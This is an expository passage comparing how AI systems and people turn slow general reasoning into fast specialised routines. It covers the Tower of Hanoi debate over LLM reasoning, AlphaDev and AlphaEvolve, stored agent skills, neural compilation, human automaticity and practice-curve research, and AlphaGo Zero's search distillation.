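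One of Sotala's examples was Yudkowsky's codic cortex, an imagined module for perceiving code. Engineers can draw a bridge, but any picture of a large program shows only a small part of it, so programmers have to piece together what the whole does. A codic cortex would perceive the program directly. Nobody has built one, and language models read code with the same layers they use for everything else. The closest thing researchers have found may be the formal-reasoning neurons in Han and colleagues' study, which matter for both arithmetic and predicting the output of short programs.

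Language models started calling programs without any such module. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes program-aided methods, in which a model turns a word problem into a short Python program and an interpreter runs it. Newer models can do this during a chain of thought. A prompt in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an openly released model, lets the model run Python up to 20 times while it reasons and tells it to use code for the heavy work.

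### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 researchers began arguing over whether a model has solved a puzzle if it can write a program for it but can't carry out the steps itself.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, we first move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest, and then move the n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

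M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, which works out as 2ⁿ − 1.

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, and fifteen take 32,767.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on this puzzle and three others. They asked for a complete list of moves and checked every move with a simulator. They analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size, gave the main models up to 64,000 tokens, and didn't let any model run code.

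The reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, did well on small stacks but began to fail at seven or eight disks. On larger stacks their accuracy fell to almost zero. Near the point of failure they also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. Lawsen estimated that writing down each move takes about 10 tokens. Twelve disks would then take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000, so a full list of moves for thirteen disks would exceed the limit of 64,000. He also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, and that the models had scored zero on them. Shojaee and colleagues later removed those puzzles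 and the stacks of more than twelve disks.

Length limits can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggested that models cut long answers short even when they have room to finish, and one model had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But if a model only stops early, the moves it does list should be correct, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a separate test of three models in which no answers were cut off. On this point the evidence favours the Apple researchers.

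Lawsen's other experiment changed what the models had to produce. He asked for a program, in the language Lua, that would print the solution for fifteen disks. The models he tried nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. Writing out the moves would have taken about 330,000. The program can be this short because it follows the three-part recipe above:

```
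move(n, from, to, spare):
    if n > 0:
        move(n − 1, from, spare, to)
        print "disk n:", from, "to", to
        move(n − 1, spare, to, from)
```

So the models could state the method but couldn't follow it reliably for a few hundred steps. Shojaee and colleagues reply that letting models use tools would have defeated the purpose. A teacher who sets an integration exam already knows the answers and wants to find out whether the student can integrate. They add that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. This is a fair point against Lawsen, because a model could have remembered the Lua function without working anything out.

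Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* agrees with Apple and notes that Herbert Simon solved the puzzle with an AI program in 1957. But it concedes that many people make mistakes with eight disks, and that we invented computers for this kind of work.

Much of the disagreement is about what to assess. The Apple study measured what the trained weights can do alone, while Lawsen came closer to measuring what a user would get from a product that can run code. A system that fails the first test but passes the second can still be useful, provided that somebody has worked out the method or the system can do so itself.

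### The same puzzle since then

Models have improved at listing moves, but they still fail as the lists get longer. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave nine kinds of puzzle to six models released in 2025. All six solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed the fourth level even though it solved about 80 per cent of the puzzles overall, more than any other model.

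Small errors add up in long lists, as they did in the graphs of 64 nodes. If a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of a perfect list is 77 per cent for eight disks, 36 per cent for ten and practically zero for fifteen.

One way round this is to ask the model for a single move at a time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system chose each move by a vote among several calls.

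Voting works when errors are rare and scattered. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that the model o4-mini was wrong on at most 8 per cent of attempts at any single move, with up to twelve disks. Taking the majority of three attempts reduces an 8 per cent error rate to about 2 per cent, and more votes reduce it further. On another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, the errors were concentrated on a few hard moves that the model got wrong more than half the time. On such moves, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Pushkin and Abbé got past them by having the model predict eight moves ahead, from more than one starting point, whenever its votes disagreed. With 13 checkers on each side, o4-mini then succeeded in 76 per cent of runs, at a size where voting on single moves had failed.

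These methods show that a learned procedure can be reliable over a very long task if ordinary code divides up the work and counts the votes. They are a very inefficient way to solve the Tower of Hanoi, because the code that passed each position to the next call could have computed all million moves in about a second.

### Programs that learned systems discovered

The recipe for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks. Learned systems have also written programs that nobody had written before.

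In 2023 Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind published AlphaDev, which searched for faster ways to sort three, four or five items. Larger sorting programs call these short routines constantly. AlphaDev built each routine as a game, adding one processor instruction per turn, and its reward depended on whether the finished routine sorted correctly and how fast it ran. For three items it found a routine with 17 instructions instead of 18. An earlier step had already put B and C in order, so C could not be smaller than B. The existing code still found the smallest of A, B and C, while AlphaDev's routine compared only A and B.

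The developers of a widely used C++ library adopted AlphaDev's sorting routines. DeepMind reported that the routines made sorting up to 70 per cent faster for five items and about 1.7 per cent faster for more than 250,000. AlphaDev's network was needed only to produce the routines, whereas the sorting network from the last section had to run for every instruction it issued, which took far more computation than it saved.

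AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve longer programs in a similar way. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers with 48 multiplications, which works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice gives 7 × 7, or 49, for four-by-four grids. AlphaEvolve's method also works on grids of blocks, so the saving grows with larger grids. Applied five times over, it multiplies grids of 1,024 rows with 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, or about 10 per cent fewer. A few weeks after AlphaEvolve's result, Jean-Guillaume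 Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a version with 48 multiplications that doesn't need complex numbers.

Google also reported that a scheduling rule written by AlphaEvolve recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide, and that a faster program for one kind of matrix multiplication cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 per cent. In November 2025 a group that included the mathematician Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several.

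All these jobs have a quick automatic test. AlphaEvolve can throw away thousands of bad ideas because a computer can count multiplications or time a program. This method wouldn't work for tasks that lack such a test, like improving a condolence letter.

### Saving programs as skills

A language model that writes a useful script usually loses it when the conversation ends. Some agents (systems that let a model take actions over many steps) keep their scripts for later. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, saved each working program in a library and built later programs out of earlier ones.

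In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025), Zora Wang, Apurva Gandhi and colleagues tested the idea on websites. After completing a task, their agent turned its series of clicks into a short program, such as one that searches a shop for a given product. It ran the program to check that it worked before saving it. The agent succeeded 23.5 per cent more often than one without saved skills, and 11.3 per cent more often than one that saved its skills as written advice. It also took fewer steps.

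*SkillsBench* (2026) tests skills, which are folders of instructions that may include scripts. Skills prepared by people raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points, though they made results worse on 16 of 84 tasks. Skills that the models wrote for themselves before attempting a task gave no benefit on average.

The two results are consistent if a saved skill's value comes from having been tested. The web agent saved only skills that had already worked, while the models in *SkillsBench* wrote skills they expected to work.

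### When a program pays for itself

Suppose a model can do a task directly at a cost of m per use. It could instead write a program that costs C to write and check, and then p each time it runs. The program saves m − p per use, so the two methods have cost the same after n uses, where

n = C/(m − p)

and the program is cheaper from then on. If p is as large as m, the program never pays for itself.

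We can work this out for the Tower of Hanoi, measuring cost in tokens. Listing the moves takes 10 tokens each. Suppose that writing the program takes 5,000 tokens, testing it takes 15,000, and calling it takes 200 each time:

| Disks | Direct cost, m | Uses before the program is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | Never |
| 5 | 310 | 182 |
| 8 | 2,550 | 9 |
| 10 | 10,230 | 2 |
| 15 | 327,670 | 1 |

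For three disks, calling the program takes longer than writing out the answer. For fifteen, it pays for itself the first time.

The table assumes that the model's own lists are correct. If only one list in four is correct, and the system can spot the bad ones, it needs four attempts on average, so m is four times as large. With eight disks, the program would then make up for C by the third use instead of the ninth. But a change in the task can require C again. A script that reads prices from a website may stop working when the page is redesigned, whereas a model that reads the page each time may hardly be affected.

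### Getting a problem into a program and the answer out

A correct program can still fail to help, because the general system has to choose it, give it the right problem and interpret its output.

Models often use tools badly. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models that could call tools for inspecting images. Some ignored what the tools returned, and others used the results but called the tools in a poorly planned order. Average scores still went up, but most of the gain came from the minority of runs in which the models used the tools well.

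A model can also make mistakes when translating a problem into code. Suppose a coat costs £80 after a 20 per cent discount, and we want the original price. A model that writes 80 × 1.2 will get the wrong answer, £96, even though the computer multiplies correctly. The right calculation is 80 ÷ 0.8, which gives £100.

The system then has to notice when a result is wrong or inconclusive. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39. A model that tests those 40 cases with a program might conclude that it always does, but for n = 40 the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that models with a code interpreter tend to narrow their reasoning in this way to what the code can compute. Their final answers improved by up to 19.3 percentage points, but their reasoning became shallower, and less coherent the more often they called the interpreter.

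That tradeoff may be reasonable for someone who needs only the number. It is worse for someone who needs a proof, or who relies on the reasoning to judge whether the number makes sense.

Mistakes in deciding when to call a program and in translating the problem for it also limit how much a better program can help. If a model calls a calculator for 95 per cent of the problems that need one, and translates 95 per cent of those correctly, it gets about 90 per cent of the problems right with its help, however good the calculator is.

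### Putting a program inside a network

Translation would be unnecessary if the program were part of the network. Huybrechs's sorting network showed that an engineer can calculate weights that carry out a program exactly. *Adaptive Neural Compilation* (Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues, 2016) also used training to make such a program faster.

Their system turns each line of a simple program into a row of weights that specifies which instruction to carry out, which stored values to use and where to put the result. Gradient descent can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice, so the researchers replaced every choice with probabilities. A line might give "add" a probability of 0.9 and divide the rest among other instructions. Training rewards the network for giving the right output and penalises every extra step. The original program is only a starting point, and the new one has to be right only on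 the kind of data the network will be given.

For addition, they started with the counting child's method. These are the average numbers of steps on four of their six tasks:

| Task | Original program | Best learned program | Researchers' best program | Training runs that found a faster program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 20 | 9 | 6 | 12% |
| Finding the kth item in a linked list | 18 | 11 | 10 | 19% |
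| Sorting lists already mostly in order | 38 | 18 | 9.5 | 74% |
| Adding 1 to every item | 40 | 16 | 34 | 84% |

In the successful addition runs, the network stopped counting and used the machine's add instruction, so the number of steps no longer depended on the numbers being added. In the last task, it ran faster than the researchers' own program by writing to several places in memory at once, each with some probability. With this method, its confidence in its output was only about 90 per cent, and nobody could turn the method back into an ordinary program that was equally fast.

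Taking fewer steps may not reduce computation, because every value is a set of probabilities. Adding two numbers between 0 and 99, for example, means considering 100 × 100 pairs. The improved program saves computation only if the weights settle on definite choices, because an engineer can then read it off them and run it as normal code. Bunel and colleagues managed this for some tasks. They also found that gradient descent makes only local changes, so on more complicated programs it stayed close to where it had started. They doubted that it would work for real applications.

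David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind put programs inside networks for a different reason, which was to test methods for working out how networks compute. Their compiler, Tracr (2023), turns short programs, such as one that sorts tokens or counts how often each appears, into the weights of a transformer. Researchers who study how a trained network works usually can't check their explanation, because nobody knows the right answer. With a Tracr network, they know which program went in and can check whether their methods recover it.

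## How human skills become automatic

After years of practice, a child who once added on her fingers can't look at 6 + 9 without thinking of 15. Psychologists call this automaticity.

### The marks of automaticity

An automatic process usually has four marks. It is fast, and it is effortless, meaning that it takes little attention and leaves us free to think about something else. It is also unintended, because it starts whether or not we mean it to, and it is hard to stop. (Speed and running unbidden are also on Fodor's list of the typical features of a module.)

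Reading is the standard example of an automatic skill, thanks to an experiment that John Ridley Stroop published in 1935. He gave students sheets of 100 colour words printed in the wrong ink, such as "red" in green, and asked them to name the inks. This took them 110 seconds on average, compared with 63 seconds for naming the same colours in plain squares. The wrong colours hardly mattered when they had to read the words and ignore the inks, which took 43 seconds, compared with 41 for words in black. The students couldn't help reading the words while naming the inks, even though it slowed them down.

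The usual explanation is that adults have had far more practice at reading words than at naming colours. Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar tested this in 1988 by teaching people to call four unfamiliar shapes "green", "pink", "orange" and "blue", and then showing them the shapes in conflicting colours. After one session, the colours slowed people down when they named the shapes, but the shapes didn't affect how fast they named the colours. After 20 sessions, the effect had reversed. Naming the shapes had become automatic enough to slow down naming the colours, which people had been doing since childhood.

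The four marks of automaticity don't always occur together, as Agnes Moors and Jan De Houwer concluded in a 2006 review. A skilled typist types fast and with little effort, but she chooses when to start and can stop in the middle of a word. Reading in Stroop's experiment is unintended and hard to stop, but it isn't quite effortless. In 1983 Daniel Kahneman and Diane Chajczyk found that a conflicting colour word causes less interference if an unrelated word appears next to it, which suggests that the two words compete for attention.

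*Automaticity revisited*, a paper on whether people always take in the meaning of the words they see, agrees with Moors and De Houwer and concludes that researchers should say which mark they mean. In a later review, *Automaticity*, Moors (2016) adds that the marks are matters of degree and that one condition can make up for another. For example, people need less attention to detect a bright shape than a faint one, so one process may seem to need less attention than another only because researchers used clearer pictures to test it. She therefore recommends asking whether one process is more automatic than another when everything else is equal.

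### Searching for letters

The experiments that did most to show how automaticity develops used a simple search task. In *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) had participants memorise up to four characters and then watch 20 displays in quick succession, each showing up to four characters. Participants then reported whether any of the memorised characters (targets) had appeared among the other characters (distractors).

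In the consistent mapping condition, targets and distractors never changed roles. For example, the targets might always be digits and the distractors always consonants. In varied mapping, a letter that was a target on one trial could be a distractor on the next.

Someone who has memorised four characters and sees four on the screen has 16 pairs to compare. With varied mapping, people did much worse as the number of pairs grew, as we would expect if they compared one pair at a time. With consistent mapping, the number of pairs made almost no difference, and people did better on even the hardest version than on the easiest version with varied mapping. Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that people were using two processes. Controlled search is slow and takes attention, but people can change it at will. Automatic detection handles everything on the screen at once, but takes a lot of practice to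 learn and is hard to suppress.

Participants already knew digits and letters as separate categories, and this alone might have made the consistent condition easy. Shiffrin and Schneider therefore repeated that condition with only consonants. For two of the four participants, the targets came from B to L and the distractors from Q to Z. The other two had the reverse. Each display showed two letters for a fifth of a second.

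At first people found just over half of the targets. After 1,500 trials they found about 90 per cent, and their false alarms had dropped from about 12 to 3 per cent. They said they repeated the memorised letters to themselves for roughly the first 600 trials and only glanced at them after that. The researchers then shortened each display to 0.12 seconds, and after another 600 trials people found about 82 per cent of the targets. With controlled search, they would have needed displays of 0.6 to 0.8 seconds to do as well.

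The researchers then swapped the two sets, so that the old distractors became the targets. Telling the participants about the swap didn't help much. They now found fewer targets than they had as beginners. Reaching 90 per cent had originally taken them about 900 trials, and now it took about 2,100. The letters they had learned to look for probably kept drawing their attention, and they may also have had to unlearn a habit of ignoring the others.

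Four people is a very small sample, and later researchers found signs that even well-practised search takes some attention. But the idea that consistency is important has held up well, and practice makes a response automatic when the same stimulus keeps requiring it.

### The practice curve

People speed up with practice at almost everything, and most of the gain comes early. Psychologists have usually described this with a power function:

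T = a + bN^(−c)

T is the time a person takes on trial N. The constant a is the time she would approach with unlimited practice, b is how much longer than a she takes on the first trial, and c determines how quickly she improves. Suppose a is 0.5 seconds, b is 4 seconds and c is 0.5. She takes 0.5 + 4, or 4.5 seconds, on trial 1, 0.5 + 4/10, or 0.9 seconds, on trial 100, and 0.5 + 4/100, or 0.54 seconds, on trial 10,000. Her time per trial falls by 3.6 seconds between trials 1 and 100, and by only 0.36 seconds over the next 9,900 trials.

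*Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes how this formula came to be treated as a law. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom compared the formula, a power function, with an exponential curve on data from 15 experiments, which ranged from motor skills to problem solving. The power function fitted better every time. After that, a theory of skill had to predict a power function to be taken seriously.

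### What practice builds

Three well-known theories do predict it, although they disagree about what goes on in a person who practises.

John Anderson proposed that a learner begins with facts she can state. Someone learning to drive a manual car, for example, knows that to change gear she should press the clutch, move the lever and release the clutch. To use these facts, she has to keep recalling them and working out what to do next. Practice compiles the facts into production rules, which link a condition directly to an action.

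Compilation has two parts. The first builds a fact into a rule, such as "if the goal is to change gear, press the clutch", so that a learner driver no longer has to recall the instruction. The second merges rules that repeatedly follow each other, so that a single rule covers both pressing the clutch and moving the lever. The driver then needs fewer steps and less working memory, the small store that holds what we are currently thinking about. Each rule also becomes stronger with use. A driver who no longer recites the instructions may have trouble teaching them to somebody else.

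Newell and Rosenbloom's theory is about chunks, which are groups of items that a person has learned to treat as one. *Learning by Chunking* (Rosenbloom and Newell, 1982) applies the theory to a task with 1,023 possible responses, in which some of ten lights come on and the person presses the matching keys. A beginner deals with one light at a time. With practice she recognises pairs of lights, then larger groups.

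The theory explains why progress slows down. Two neighbouring lights can be on or off in only four ways, so a chunk for one of those patterns is useful about once in four trials. Five lights have 32 patterns, so a chunk for one of them is useful about once in 32 trials. A chunk for all ten would save the most time, but she would need it only about once in a thousand trials. Small chunks therefore help almost at once, while big ones take a very long time to learn. In a computer model, Rosenbloom and Newell found that chunking reduced the number of steps in the task.

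In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, Logan (1988) argued that a skill can become automatic without any improvement in the slow method the learner starts with. Each time a child works out by counting that 6 + 9 is 15, she stores a separate memory of it, which Logan calls an instance. The next time she sees 6 + 9, she starts counting while her memories of the problem are being retrieved, and she uses whichever answer comes first. As she stores more memories, it becomes more likely that one will be retrieved before she finishes counting.

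Rolling dice and keeping only the lowest number shows why this speeds her up. One die averages 3.5. The lowest of two dice averages 2.5, the lowest of four 1.8, and the lowest of eight 1.3. Each doubling helps less than the one before, as on the practice curve. The results also become less spread out, because with many dice the lowest number is nearly always 1 or 2. Logan predicted that the variation in a person's times would also shrink along a power function, with the same exponent c as their average time, which no other theory of skill predicted.

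When Logan simulated races at a range of speeds, the step-by-step method won only 21 per cent of the time after 16 encounters with a problem, and 16 per cent after 32. On his account, automaticity can begin within a single session. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants may have needed so many trials partly because groups of letters are hard to remember.

The three theories differ most clearly in what they predict when a practised person meets new items of the same kind:

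| What practice builds | What happens with new items |
|---|---|
| Compiled rules | She stays fast if the same rules apply |
| Chunks | She is fast where the new items contain familiar chunks |
| Remembered instances | She goes back to the slow method |

Alphabet arithmetic is a convenient test because adults have had no practice at it. In this task, A + 2 = C is true because C is two letters after A. Beginners count through the alphabet, so they take longer to check a problem that adds 5 than one that adds 2. In 1991 Logan and Stuart Klapp found that after about 12 sessions people took equally long for both. When the problems used letters they hadn't practised, people again took longer to check those that added larger numbers. They had learned the answers to the problems they practised but were still no better at counting through the alphabet.

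Memory for particular answers can't explain every skill. An experienced driver, for example, can handle junctions she has never seen. Moors distinguishes practising a procedure on the same items from practising it on changing items. Practice on changing items makes the procedure itself more automatic. Both kinds of learning probably occur, and most skills may involve some of each. They are hard to tell apart in an experiment because remembering one problem can also help with a similar one.

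### Averages and individuals

In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort challenged the power law itself. Earlier researchers had mostly averaged the times of many people before fitting a curve. When Heathcote and his colleagues fitted each person separately, using 17 sets of data, an exponential curve was better in most cases:

T = a + be^(−rN)

On an exponential curve, every trial removes the same fraction of the improvement that is still possible. On a power curve, the fraction gets smaller and smaller, as if the person were losing her ability to learn. Here are two curves that both start at 4.5 seconds and reach 0.9 on trial 100:

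| Trial | Power curve (seconds) | Exponential curve (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 1.76 | 3.74 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 199 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Averaging can make exponential learners look like power-law learners. Suppose two people each start 4 seconds above their best possible time. One halves her remaining gap every 10 trials and the other every 100. Their average gap halves after 26 trials, but takes another 74 trials to halve again and about 100 more to halve a third time. Each person is still halving her own gap at the same rate as before, but the fast learner has almost no gap left, so the average now depends on the slow one.

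Evans and colleagues, who include Heathcote and Brown, reanalysed the same data with better statistics and added a constant that slows early improvement. In a clear majority of the tasks, an exponential curve with this delay fit best, meaning that people improved slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

This is a problem for the theories that had counted the power law as a success, especially Logan's, which derives it from the race between memories. Evans and colleagues point out that a power curve drops most steeply at the start, so a delay counts against it. They also tested a power curve with a delay, and it usually did worse than the exponential one. Logan's theory also predicts that the variation in people's times falls along with the average, and it does. But this is weak evidence for his theory, because response times nearly always vary less when they are shorter.

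In a difficult version of alphabet arithmetic, with problems like F + 9 = O, Timothy Rickard found that the time people took to solve a particular problem could stay flat for a while and then drop suddenly. This fits the idea that people switch methods, counting through the alphabet until they can remember the answer. Averaging over many problems hides the drops because they happen at different times.

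### What changes in the brain

Brain scans show which regions are more active by measuring changes in blood oxygen. When people begin an unfamiliar task, parts of the frontal, cingulate and parietal cortex involved in attention and control are usually active. In 2005 Jason Chein and Walter Schneider compared many scanning studies and found that activity in these regions tends to fall with practice, whatever the task.

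A weaker brain signal after practice could mean that the task needs less control, but it could also mean that the person finishes sooner. A region that is active for half a second gives a weaker signal than one that is active for four seconds. Studies that set the pace of the task are therefore more informative than studies that let people speed up.

Danielle Bassett and colleagues (2015) had twenty people practise sequences of ten key presses for six weeks, and scanned each person's brain four times. They divided the brain into 112 regions and measured how closely the activity of each pair rose and fell together. As people practised, the visual regions and the motor regions became more independent of each other. In Simon's terms, the system became more nearly decomposable. People whose control regions in the frontal and cingulate cortex disengaged sooner also learned faster.

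The experiment doesn't show that this separation causes fast performance, because fast performance could also cause the separation. Pressing keys in a fixed order is also a very simple skill that requires no decisions once the sequence is known.

### A region for reading

Practice can also produce a specialised brain region. A patch of cortex on the underside of the left hemisphere, towards the back, responds more strongly to written words than to other images. Laurent Cohen and Stanislas Dehaene named it the visual word form area. It is in almost the same place in nearly everyone who can read, whether they read English, Hebrew or Chinese.

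Evolution can't have specialised a brain region for reading, because writing is only a little over 5,000 years old and most people never learned to read until the last two centuries. In 2010, Dehaene and colleagues scanned adults in Brazil and Portugal, including some who had never been to school and some who had learned to read as adults. The better people read, the more strongly the brain's reading region responded to written words, even in those who had learned as adults.

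The region also seems to be necessary for fluent reading. In 2006 Raphaël Gaillard and colleagues reported on a man whose surgeons had removed a small piece of cortex next to the region to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could still recognise faces and objects, but he read slowly and needed more time for longer words. Other patients can read but no longer recognise faces, so the cases together show a double dissociation between reading and face recognition.

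The position of the visual word form area seems to depend on connections that exist before a child can read. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight, and found that the connections at five predicted where the area would appear. It may therefore be a learned module in a place that evolved for something else, which Dehaene and Cohen call neuronal recycling. In 2021 Marisa Nordt and colleagues followed children over several years and found that as the areas that respond most to words and faces grew, areas that had responded most to hands and other limbs shrank.

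Cathy Price and Joseph Devlin argued in 2003 that calling it a word area was a mistake, because it is also active when people name pictures or repeat words they hear. One could reply that an area can be specialised for words and still have other uses. Finer scans have complicated the question. Minye Zhan and colleagues reported in 2023 that the area consists of several small patches. People who read English and French used the same patches for both languages, while some who read English and Chinese had patches that responded more strongly to Chinese characters.

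A specialised brain region can appear long before a skill is automatic. Dehaene and colleagues scanned ten children repeatedly during their first year of school and found that one such region began to respond to words within a few months. At that stage, children still sound out words with a lot of effort.

### The price of automaticity

An automatic response can go wrong when the situation changes. Logan gives the example of a driver who sets out for a restaurant with a visiting scholar, gets absorbed in the conversation and arrives at the office instead, because the familiar route keeps triggering the usual turns. Participants in the search experiments had the same difficulty after the swap, even though they were paying attention and knew what had changed.

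Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) showed that such errors can stay hidden when people have time to think. They taught people which key to press for each of several symbols, then swapped some of the keys. People who had practised for days could give the new response if they had enough time, but often pressed the old key when they had to respond within about half a second. They still prepared the old response first and needed a moment to replace it. People who had practised only briefly didn't make this mistake.

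In a 2022 review, Yue Du, John Krakauer and Adrian Haith argued that individual steps within a skill may become habits while the rest of the skill stays flexible. A driver who chooses a different destination every day can still reach for the gear lever on the wrong side of a hired car.

Experts may also lose the ability to recall the steps of a skill. In a 2014 study by Kristy Snyder and colleagues, skilled typists could place only about 15 of the 26 letters correctly on a blank keyboard from memory, although they typed around 70 words a minute.

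Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr (2001) found that experienced golfers gave fuller descriptions than beginners of how to putt in general, but remembered less about the putt they had just made. When the experienced golfers used an oddly shaped and weighted putter, which forced them to pay attention again, they remembered their putts in more detail.

Skilled people sometimes choke, which means doing worse than usual because the stakes are high. One theory is that pressure distracts them. Another is that it makes them watch what they are doing, which breaks an automatic action back into separate steps. Practising with distractions should help if the first theory is right, and practising while somebody watches should help if the second is.

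Beilock and Carr had three groups of beginners learn to putt. One group practised normally, another listened to a list of words while putting, and a third practised in front of a video camera. They then put everyone under pressure by offering money for doing better. The first two groups got worse, while the camera group improved. For putting, this supports the theory that people choke because they watch themselves.

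In the same study, pressure did not harm alphabet arithmetic. Someone who remembers that A + 2 is C has no sequence of steps for pressure to disrupt. Three years later, Beilock, Carr and two colleagues found that pressure did lower people's scores on difficult sums they hadn't practised, probably because worry took up the working memory they needed. Once they had practised the same sums enough to remember the answers, pressure no longer made a difference.

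## What automatic skills imply for machines

The way people become skilled suggests an argument about AI:

1. People approach a new task with slow, general reasoning.
2. Practice turns that reasoning into a fast routine specialised for the task.
3. A general machine faces the same tradeoff between flexibility and speed.
4. So a general machine will build specialised routines too.

Psychology mostly supports the first two steps. The third needs evidence from machines. The fourth doesn't follow even if the others are true, because machines may be able to gain speed in ways that people can't.

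### How far the argument fits people

A beginner at alphabet arithmetic is slow, but counting through the alphabet is a narrow procedure that she learned as a child. She uses general reasoning to work out from a few words of instruction that this procedure will do the job. Some skills start with even less reasoning. Children learn to walk and to speak their first language without anyone giving them a method. The first step of the argument therefore best fits skills that someone can explain to a beginner.

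The second step holds only if the task stays the same. In Shiffrin and Schneider's experiments, search became automatic only when targets and distractors never swapped roles. Psychologists also disagree about whether practice builds a routine, as Anderson proposed, or mainly adds to a store of remembered answers, as Logan proposed. A machine could copy Logan's learner by keeping a table of its past answers, which would be very fast but wouldn't help with a new problem.

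### A module for acquiring skills

A commenter on Armstrong's 2014 post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* proposed that the closest thing to a general module is one that isn't intelligent by itself but acquires skills by building specialised modules. The commenter thought that people can acquire a skill only if they can map its domain onto a way of thinking that their brains already support. On this view, someone with a few extra ways of thinking could seem superintelligent, because she would solve problems in ways nobody else could.

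The commenter may well have been Kaj Sotala. Armstrong thanks "Kaj" at the top of the post for prompting it, and Sotala's 2012 paper had described a digital mind that designs its own modules.

The Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence*, a 2002 essay by Peter Voss, contrasts built-in specialisations such as face recognition with a general ability to acquire new ones. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, a later forum post, considers the stronger hypothesis that any efficient general problem-solver is a combination of many narrow ones. Such a system might also create new narrow ones as needed.

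Another commenter on Armstrong's post worried that such a system might be very good at making specialists and terrible at deciding which ones to make. Practice doesn't help with that decision, because it makes people faster at whatever they happen to repeat.

People can acquire new skills as they go about their lives. For most chat models, the nearest equivalent to this ability is gradient descent, which developers run before release and then stop. Like Drexler's imagined expert who can't form long-term memories, the released model keeps its skills but can't turn slow reasoning into a fast routine for later use. Its developers could turn that reasoning into a routine for it, and researchers have tried several ways to do so.

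### Training a network to predict a search

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, is the best-known machine that turned slow deliberation into quick judgement. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe how it did this with one network and a hand-written search in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each legal move and estimates who will win. The search uses these numbers to decide which sequences of moves to explore. In training, it ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation followed promising moves until it reached an unexplored position, which the network then evaluated.

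The search visits good moves more often, so the program turns the number of visits N into new probabilities:

π(a) is proportional to N(a)^(1/τ)

Here a is a move, and τ is a setting that controls how strongly the program favours the most visited move. Suppose the network gives three legal moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the search visits them 400, 1,000 and 200 times and τ is 1, the new probabilities are 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125, so the second move replaces the first as the most probable.

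Gradient descent then adjusts the network so that it would have given those answers without searching. The loss is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖w‖²

where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, v is the network's prediction of z, and p(a) is the probability the network gave to move a. The last term penalises large weights. In our example the middle term is 1.13, and it would fall to 0.90 if the network matched the search exactly.

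A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network a better target. Yudkowsky described this loop as a form of capability amplification, an idea he credited to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it could search for five seconds per move. The network alone, always playing the move it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75 per cent of the time. With a gap of 2,130 points, the usual formula predicts that the network alone would beat the full program about once in 210,000 games, though we shouldn't trust the formula for a gap this large.

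The network was still a strong player. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 using search, had a rating of 3,144. The network alone was rated 89 points lower, so it should win about 37 per cent of games against AlphaGo Fan.

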